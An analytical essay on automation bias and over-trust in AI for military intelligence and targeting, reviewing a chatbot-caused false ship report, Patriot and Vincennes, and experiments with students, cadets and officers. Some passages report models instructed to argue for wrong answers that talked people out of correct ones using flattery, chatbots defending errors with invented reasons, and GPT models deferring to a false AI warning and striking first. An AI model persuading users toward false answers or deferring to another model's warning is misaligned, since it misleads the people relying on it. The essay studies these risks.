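Suppose an officer doubts the report about the ship, then finds a second document from another headquarters that also describes nuclear components on board. The officer should become much more confident if the second writer had separate evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo, but the document adds nothing if its writer summarised the first report. The document could look the same on the officer's screen in either case.

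In the smuggling example from the previous section, each check flags 95% of guilty ships and 1% of innocent ones, and a second independent flag raises the chance of guilt from 0.9% to 47%.

Let c be the chance that the second report is a copy of the first. A copy always repeats the flag, so the chance of a second flag is c + (1 − c) × 0.95 if the ship is guilty and c + (1 − c) × 0.01 if it is innocent. If c is 10%, these chances are 95.5% and 10.9%. The second flag is then only about 9 times as likely for a guilty ship as for an innocent one, whereas an independent flag would be 95 times as likely.

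| Chance that the second report is a copy | Chance that the ship is guilty after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.9% |

A second report loses most of its value if there is even a one-in-ten chance that it copies the first. A good independent check seldom flags an innocent ship, so when two reports both flag one, copying is the more likely explanation. An officer who doesn't know where the reports' information came from has no good way to estimate that chance, and will often treat it as zero.

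This problem is older than language models. In 2001 and 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports of an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The reports turned out to be based on forged documents, so the second and third added little to the first.

Language models make copying faster and harder to notice. A person who copies a report usually keeps some of its phrases, which another reader may recognise, but a model can reword the claim completely each time. Copies can also end up among a model's sources. If five offices summarise the report about the ship and store their summaries, a chatbot that searches those files a month later may find five documents that agree and cite them all. Correcting the original won't remove the copies unless someone kept track of where they went. There is no public evidence that this happened with the Chinese ship, but the report did circulate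 widely before anyone caught the error.

The news coverage of the case went through a similar process. A reader could find a dozen articles about the ship, in two languages, and think the story was well confirmed, but they all rely on CNN's four sources. Details also changed between reports. CNN described preparations to intercept and board the ship, but Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, wrote that the United States had "nearly attacked" it, and the newsletter that Sommer reposted mentioned a "military strike". In Diario Panorama's *Una IA generó una falsa alarma sobre un buque chino* (2026), the supposed weapons components became nuclear weapons. In a single article, The Straits Times blamed the analyst in the summary and the chatbot in the text for misidentifying the cargo.

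Readers could correct these changes because most of the articles named CNN and linked to its story. This provenance was useful even though nobody outside CNN can question the story's sources.

### Did the review work?

In the review's favor, a person found the error in time. The late timing is not a fault in itself. Preparing a boarding team and launching aircraft take relatively few resources and are reversible, so a fairly small chance of finding nuclear components could justify them. Boarding a Chinese ship is much harder to undo. A staff that receives hundreds of reports can't investigate them all in depth, so it makes sense to look hardest at those about to lead to an irreversible action.

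That defence works only if the closer look was planned. CNN's account, at least as others quote it, doesn't explain why officials looked again. If they always trace the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the same check would probably have happened the next time, but if they looked again only because one officer happened to find the report odd, the operation was stopped by luck.

A single success is also weak evidence that a check is reliable, because a check that misses half of all such errors would still have had a 50% chance of catching this one. The public also might not hear about the misses. A wrongful boarding of a Chinese ship would make the news, but a false report that only sent a patrol to the wrong place or put an innocent company on a watch list probably would not.

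The earlier failures are easier to judge. The analyst, any reviewers before publication and the first commanders to act on the report all missed the error, though any of them could easily have asked where the claim about the cargo came from. In The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times interview, Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. This seems right, but a command that receives a report without its sources has to reconstruct the evidence before it can verify anything, and it may have only an hour to do so. The people who stopped it deserve credit, but on balance the episode looks more like a near failure than a success, because the organisation had let a chatbot's guess get as far as a boarding team.

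The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer because they trusted it too much or because they were too rushed to check it. The public accounts don't make clear which.

### What a consumer can still see

A consumer who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying may get an answer just as wrong as the one in the intelligence report, but the consumer knows that a chatbot produced it, can see the question that led to it, and can ask for the sources. Fortune (2024) reported the view in US intelligence that generative AI was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". That is sensible advice for anyone using a chatbot, but the officers who received the report about the ship could not follow it because they didn't know that generative AI had been involved.

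The analyst, however, saw the answer in its original form and still passed it on. Users who know that a chatbot produced a claim can be careful with it, but many won't be. Consumers also pass on answers without saying where they got them. A lawyer who pastes an invented case into a brief puts the judge in much the same position as the officers.

A judge can look up the case in a public database, but an officer who wants to check an intercept may need a clearance for that kind of source, and even then may have to ask another organisation to find the recording. Consumers also usually keep a chatbot's answer to themselves or share it with a few people who can ask where it came from, while an analyst writes a report for hundreds of strangers to act on.

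## Over-trust, under-trust and calibrated reliance

The analyst who reported nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship had accepted a chatbot's false claim, and commanders then accepted it from the analyst. The analyst may have shown automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders over-trusted an intelligence report, since they didn't know that a chatbot was involved.

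*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. If staff at Central Command stopped checking the age of their information on the school in Minab because they expected Maven to flag it, they made an error of omission. A language model can cause the same kind of error by leaving a message out of a summary.

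Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-trust, means rejecting a machine's output when it is accurate enough to rely on. Calibrated reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, because a person who could always tell when the machine was wrong would have little need for it.

### Why frequent agreement is not bias

Suppose a system gives two officers the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

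| | Officer A follows | Officer A rejects | Officer B follows | Officer B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right recommendations | 88 | 2 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 wrong recommendations | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Both officers accept 90 of the system's 100 recommendations. But A makes 96 good decisions, accepting 88 correct recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones, while B makes 82, accepting 81 correct recommendations and rejecting 1 wrong one. B accepts nine recommendations in ten whether they are right or wrong, and would do better to accept all 100. B both over-trusts and under-trusts the system, but an audit that counted only how often officers accept its advice would show no difference between A and B.

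Even complete deference to an automated system can be the right policy. During catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots are instructed to keep both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more safely than a person can. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites this as a case where the system is more trustworthy than elite pilots.

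A bad decision after bad advice doesn't prove automation bias. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are right, and an officer can't tell which ones and would be right less often alone. The officer should follow them all, and will be wrong ten times. To show bias, researchers have to show that the officer had evidence against the advice, or that similar officers do better without it. The second test needs a comparison group, and *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of the research, found that few studies reported whether the difference from such a group was statistically significant.

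### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery can identify and fire at incoming aircraft and missiles by itself, or wait for a person to approve each shot. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of that war's friendly-fire incidents, the battery was waiting for approval and a person approved a shot at a track the battery had misidentified, which is an error of commission.

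The crews may have trusted the system more than its accuracy warranted. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions over Iraq, and Iraq fired comparatively few missiles, so even a small rate of misidentification would make many of the alarms false. But the crews had seconds to decide and a real missile could have killed them, so even a fairly low probability that an alarm was real could have justified firing.

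The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training relied on what critics called rote drills. The Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. A 2005 Defense Science Board review found fault with the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The case does seem to be automation bias, but much of the bias came from the doctrine, and a crew that followed its training was not being careless.

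On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS combat system tracks aircraft and guides missiles, much as the Patriot does. According to Kahn and colleagues, it had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

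Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, a bias against the machine. The Navy did teach its sailors to rely on themselves, and a 1991 training manual, for example, warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. But if the crew never took in what AEGIS was showing them, as Kahn and colleagues themselves say, they could not have been rejecting it. It seems more likely that the crew misread the data under stress and saw the attack they expected.

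Teaching the crew to trust AEGIS would not have helped much if they misread it, but a clearer display might have. A language model that put "the aircraft is climbing and transmitting a civilian code" on the screen could have helped them understand what they missed in the raw data. This is a good argument for language models in a command post, provided the model still gives the same report when an officer asks why the fighter is descending.

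### What a chatbot adds to an alarm

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and a target-detection system draws a box around a vehicle or, by mistake, a tree. A language model also gives reasons, answers follow-up questions and may agree with whatever its user already thinks.

Unlike an alarm, an explanation gives the reader something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look rigorous. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with a model, but it cites evidence that explanations can make serious errors harder to notice.

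*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of the effect of conversation. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the last of the five was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer to it. Students who discussed this question with the model gave up their correct answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only a one-line hint with no reasons.

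In another experiment, students came to accept the language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The model had been instructed to persuade, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would reach unintentionally. Still, a chatbot may defend its mistakes with invented reasons.

A follow-up question is a weak check on a chatbot's answer, because the same model answers it. People may also ask fewer follow-up questions when the chatbot is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants asked them 34% of the time when the chatbot was right and 29% when it was wrong. Participants' own answers were correct 67% of the time when the chatbot was right and 25% when it was wrong, yet they were slightly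 more confident when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the chatbot's wrong answers matched people's own wrong intuitions.

A chatbot that agrees with its user can make this worse because, unlike an alarm, it changes its output to suit the user. Washington Technology cites a Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirming evidence would, making them more confident but no more accurate.

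### Experiments with wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

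| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. But people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, many of them presumably with the same tempting answer, so a lot of those who followed the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. A better estimate of the harm is the drop in accuracy from 46% for people working alone to 32% when the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot was right about as often as it was wrong, people with it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it.

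Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, which was more than their accuracy rose. That is a problem if a commander uses an analyst's confidence to judge how much to rely on a report.

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, while an intelligence analyst can say that nobody knows. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that option, with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and any advice came from a model that nearly always got these details wrong. In the first experiment, people without the advice declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask for it declined 6% of the time. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages, the rate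 fell from 35% to 1%.

In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 points. The experiment used questions and a model chosen to produce errors, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for intelligence work. A staff with no information about a convoy should say so, so that the commander knows to send a drone, but a plausible chatbot answer can hide the gap.

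Nearly all the participants in these experiments were civilians, mostly students and people recruited online, with little at stake. Far fewer experiments have used military scenarios. Some evidence from medicine suggests that professional training is not enough to prevent over-trust. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. In a randomised trial described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians using a leading language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

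### How an officer comes to over-trust a report

The evidence that time pressure causes over-trust is mixed. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, whose abstract is reprinted in Ethical Psychology (2026), lists it as a cause of automation bias, along with workload and task complexity. But when Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 people in their second experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72% of the time, against 75% for people with no time limit. The limit made people worse at solving puzzles but not noticeably more credulous. In a headquarters, haste may instead do harm by leaving no time to find the original intercept.

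Volume has a similar effect. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias is associated with mental load, and that it also occurs when people have only one task, typically a diagnosis that is hard to verify. Much intelligence analysis fits that description. The load also tends to grow during a war. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that forces work through their prepared target list in about two weeks, and commanders then demand new targets fast.

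Readers can also trust a report too much because of its wording. A human expert's advice usually contains some hesitation, which prompts the listener to question it, but AI "carries few markers of doubt", Shaw writes in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Readers can't easily compensate by judging the content. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated a chatbot's correct answers 3.77 for accuracy on average and its incorrect ones 3.62.

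In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the surer students were of their own answer, the less often the model changed their minds. Such confidence protects an officer who is right from being misled by the model. But an officer who is sure that an attack is coming may approve a false report of one without checking it, much as the Vincennes crew seem to have accepted their own misreading.

There is less direct evidence about the effect of a superior's endorsement. Research on persuasion has long found that people rely more on sources they consider credible, and a general is a credible source. If a general forwards an assessment with approval, a major may assume that the general's staff checked it, while the staff assumed that the analyst had. In that case, their approval adds no evidence that the assessment is correct. The major may also keep quiet about a doubt that would have been easy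 to raise with a colleague, because contradicting a general is risky.

Officers who don't know how language models work may also miss the warning signs. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots did better and people who trusted them more did worse. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. A little experience may be worse than none, since Kahn and colleagues cite research in which slight familiarity with a technology led to overconfidence. Military users may not get much help from suppliers. The former official who described the wartime demand for targets guessed that the AI companies had at most one or two support staff on site.

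### The accuracy paradox

The last cause of over-trust is a good record, which is the hardest to prevent because trusting a reliable source is usually sensible. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students learned after each conversation whether the model had been right. The model talked them out of a correct answer 67% of the time after it had been right four times, and still did so 21% of the time after it had been wrong four times.

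Students who got no such feedback didn't learn to tell the two models apart. The model with the perfect record persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Their trust started high and didn't depend on the model's record. Intelligence staffs often work without feedback too. CNN, for instance, could not find out what the Chinese ship was carrying. A model may therefore get a good reputation in a headquarters because nobody learned that its answers were wrong.

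Lyell and Coiera's review reports that consistently accurate automation leads people to make more automation-bias errors. In the classic experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), subjects flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. Those whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the system was their only task, subjects caught its failures very well, however reliable it was.

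Checking takes effort, which probably explains why people keep checking a tool that fails now and then but check less when errors are rare. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found no errors will reasonably stop checking, and then miss the error in the 51st.

Better tools are usually not more dangerous, although the word "paradox" can suggest that they are. If a tool is right 90% of the time and its users catch seven errors in ten, they miss three errors per 100 answers. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, they would miss only 0.9 per 100, even if they caught just one error in ten. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a real example, in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias, but the clinicians made far fewer mistakes overall.

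This arithmetic assumes that errors occur at random. An adversary who can plant a false document can choose when the model is wrong, so the tool's average accuracy hardly matters. The deception has a 30% chance of getting past users of the first tool and a 90% chance of getting past users of the second. A headquarters with an excellent model may therefore make fewer mistakes in an ordinary month but still be easier to fool when the enemy has prepared a deception. Most consumers don't face this risk to the same degree.

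More reliable automation may not always make people worse at catching its errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that people trusted highly reliable automation more but were no worse at rejecting its wrong advice. The participants had to judge each piece of advice, which probably kept them more alert than an operator watching for a rare fault.

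### Training, accountability and scepticism

Soldiers differ from the students in these experiments in ways that could protect them. Kahn argues that armed forces could manage AI better than companies do, because they control their own training, test their equipment thoroughly and have decades of experience with automated weapons. But the Patriot case shows that control over training can also spread a bad habit to every battery at once, so the content of the training matters more than the amount.

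In a hiring experiment reported in *Check the box!*, researchers warned one group that the AI system made errors and told another that they were responsible for the decision. In the first task, the warned group clicked in the detailed information about candidates an average of 22 times, compared with 14.5 for the responsible group and 12 for people told neither. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 30 people and the number of clicks varied widely within groups, but it suggests that specific knowledge of a system's faults prompts more checking than a reminder of responsibility.

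An officer's responsibility is much more serious than a line in the instructions, since people may die and the officer may face an inquiry. Experiments can only imitate this with small sums of money, which do have some effect. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the rest, and accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they were better calibrated and not just more suspicious. Because they received the money and the feedback together, it is unclear which caused the improvement.

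In one of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, 2% of people with AI advice declined to answer when no money was at stake, and 8% declined when they could gain or lose ten cents per answer. With neither AI advice nor money, 32% declined. An officer may be much more careful when lives are at stake rather than ten cents, but higher stakes can only help if the officer has some way to find out whether the report is true.

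Accountability can also make officers more likely to follow the system. Suppose an inquiry would judge an officer reckless for overruling a correct warning, but would regard one who followed a false warning as having done what the system advised. Following the system is then safer for an officer's career, even when the officer suspects it is wrong. Whether accountability leads to more checking depends on whether the organisation also protects people who overrule the system for good reasons.

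Professional scepticism is probably the strongest protection, because analysts learn to ask how a source knows what it claims. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy thinking problems through, and those who scored higher on a reasoning test, did better when the chatbot was wrong. But scepticism can also be excessive. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation because they expect it to be flawless, so one visible error reduces their trust too much. An officer who had prepared to board the Chinese ship might well distrust the next report of weapons at sea, even if it were true.

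## What experiments on automation bias in military decisions have found

A few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks, some with cadets or soldiers as participants. Participants deferred to machines less than critics of military AI had feared. But most of the studies did not measure whether people could tell true output from false, and only one presented the advice as coming from a language model.

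### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They had learned three features to look for, such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, but made the advice right or wrong at random.

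People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored everyone on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with slightly higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

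The last figure is less certain than the other two because the model used data from very few experts. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

A bigger problem is that switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one as well as the reverse, so it is not the same as automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a thoroughly tested system, and participants had no way of knowing that the advice was no better than their own guesses.

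The paper's appendix reports how often people who switched answers after AI advice corrected a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice and knew little about AI, only about half of the switches corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew the most. This is the study's best evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use it well, although people who know more about AI may simply look at pictures more carefully.

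Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. Of the 529 cadets invited in May 2025, 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

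Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages look low partly because the advice was right in some of those rounds. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the paper's estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets made the error about half as often as civilians.

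The paper's second finding is that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure, which would otherwise indicate serious algorithm aversion, seems to result from the way the paper counts rounds. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds in total. The paper's total is 1,592, so it must include nearly every round with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

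A rough correction makes the cadets look much better. They played 516 of these rounds, so the AI was right in about 258 and wrong in about 258. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice, the AI would have disagreed with them in the numbers of rounds shown here.

| | AI disagreed with the cadet | Cadet switched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 59 | 29 | 49% |
| AI was wrong | 199 | 20 | 10% |

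On these estimates, the cadets were about five times as likely to switch when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Their first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice. If only 65% were right, the shares switching would be 32% when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. That is still fairly good use of an AI that was wrong half the time, and it was possible because the cadets could look at the aircraft themselves.

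The reason the cadets did better than the civilians is less clear. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. Many of the civilians may also not have been trying, since they got only 52% of the practice rounds right with no time limit and the whole aircraft in view. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of effort. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

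Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it had not, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, without explaining the difference.) Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The paper treats the cadets' response to testing as a sign that they are well calibrated. That would be true in an army that tests its software honestly, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. People who rely on such signals are easier to mislead when the signals are false, as happened with the standard format of the report on the Chinese ship.

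### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest experimental study of military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause extensive harm to civilians and their property, and weaker when the system explained its recommendation.

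Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is evidently the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study. Neither his essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap.

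The study is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine simply because it is one. It had far more military participants than any of the other experiments, and they came from armed forces that already use such systems.

But it does not show that the participants were good at spotting false output, because it compared human and machine sources, not real and mistaken targets. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, 90 on real targets and 10 on mistaken ones. Officers who distrust the system but can't tell its good proposals from its bad ones might reject 20% of each, turning down 18 real targets and 2 mistaken ones and approving the other 8 mistakes. A better measure of skill is the share of real targets they approve minus the share of mistaken ones they approve. Here that is 80% minus 80%, or zero, the same as if they had approved everything.

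Low approval of strikes based on the system's reports may not be a bias. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts' reports are right 90% of the time and the system's reports 80% of the time. If few civilians are near the target, the officer might need to be only 60% sure, and would approve strikes based on either kind of report. If many civilians are nearby, the officer might need to be 85% sure, and would approve only strikes based on the analysts' reports. Approval would then differ between human and machine reports when collateral damage is high, as it did in the experiment, even though the officer applied the same reasoning in both cases. This would be aversion only if the system was more accurate than the officer believed.

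According to the abstract, the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but more detail could also raise approval of good and bad recommendations alike. A reader of the paper who commented on Schneier's post reports that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If that is right, some approvals depended on who was reviewing the recommendation, regardless of the quality of the intelligence.

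### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers asked whether image-recognition labels change a decision to shoot. Two reports, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* and Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, cover the same experiments, so they count as one study.

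The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, four of whom said they had combat experience. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol and watched 12 short clips in which a stranger approached. The stranger carried a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone, and the gunner either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had correct or incorrect text labels like those that AI software puts on a video feed, and others had none. The labels made no difference for the first 54 participants, who saw clear footage, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

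In the clear footage, the researchers estimated that gunners had a 94% chance of making the correct decision when a man in uniform carried a rifle, but only a 32% chance when he carried a camera. About two-thirds of them would therefore have shot the man with the camera, an error the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels did not noticeably improve the gunners' decisions.

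However, ignoring the labels was sensible, because half of them were wrong and the briefing had warned participants that they could be. Dobos and colleagues think the warning may explain part of the result, along with people's habit of trusting their own eyes. The experiment doesn't show what gunners would do with labels that had been right for months.

It was also too small to rule out a fairly large effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

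Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also write that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, because in the clear footage 96% of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire. That can't be right if most participants shot the man with the camera. The 96% appears to be how often a decision to hold fire was correct, not how often participants held fire when they should have. These trainees were too quick to shoot, so the study gives little support to the idea that human caution will make up for a machine's mistakes.

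### A false warning of nuclear attack

An undergraduate thesis comes closest to testing how people use a language model in a crisis. In the experiment, 113 people went through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also read a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the author controlled its content.

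After each of the first four crises, participants learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share that struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| AI had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI had raised one obvious false alarm | 9.1% |

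The false assessment drew only on the 25 indicators that participants could read themselves. It still more than tripled the share who started a nuclear war, but only if it came from a system with a clean record. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who took advice from a chatbot.

The percentages correspond to about 3, 11 and 4 people, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain. About two-thirds of participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so people might have followed a general's bad advice just as readily.

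Seeing the AI fail once brought strikes back down to the level of the group without AI. People may have read the indicators more carefully, or they may have ignored the AI. The fifth crisis can't distinguish the two because the AI's warning was false, so both habits lead to the right answer. A fair test would also need a crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were hard to read.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also went through the simulation, ten times in each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to test whether a model that reviews another model's warning will simply defer to it.

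### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers with more command experience than cadets. They were studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army used in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its accuracy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. The table gives some of the average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

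| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.70 |
| Lowest accuracy in the survey | 0.59 |
| Control shared with a person | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

These preferences are sensible, and the officers seem unlikely to accept whatever a computer tells them. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the survey asked about trust and gave them no advice to accept or reject. It also stated each system's accuracy, whereas an intelligence report comes without an error rate. The technologies it described worked on the ground, in the air or in space and carried out tasks such as strikes, so they sound more like drones than like an assistant that drafts assessments. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes carry over to strategic decisions, which is plausible but untested.

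The West Point data suggest that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. Cadets scored slightly higher than comparable civilians on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 versus 0.59), but followed its wrong advice half as often. Attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. Which group appears more trusting also depends on the question, since more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians mostly agreed.

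Asking officers whether they trust AI is still worthwhile, because their trust affects what they will buy and permit. But their answers don't show what an officer will do with a particular report during a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety that officers would experience in one.

### Twenty seconds per target

Reports from Gaza suggest much less caution than the Israeli experiments do. In 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. According to CIGI's *AI at War*, which summarises the investigation, Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, although about 10% of the identifications were reportedly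 wrong.

If both numbers are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

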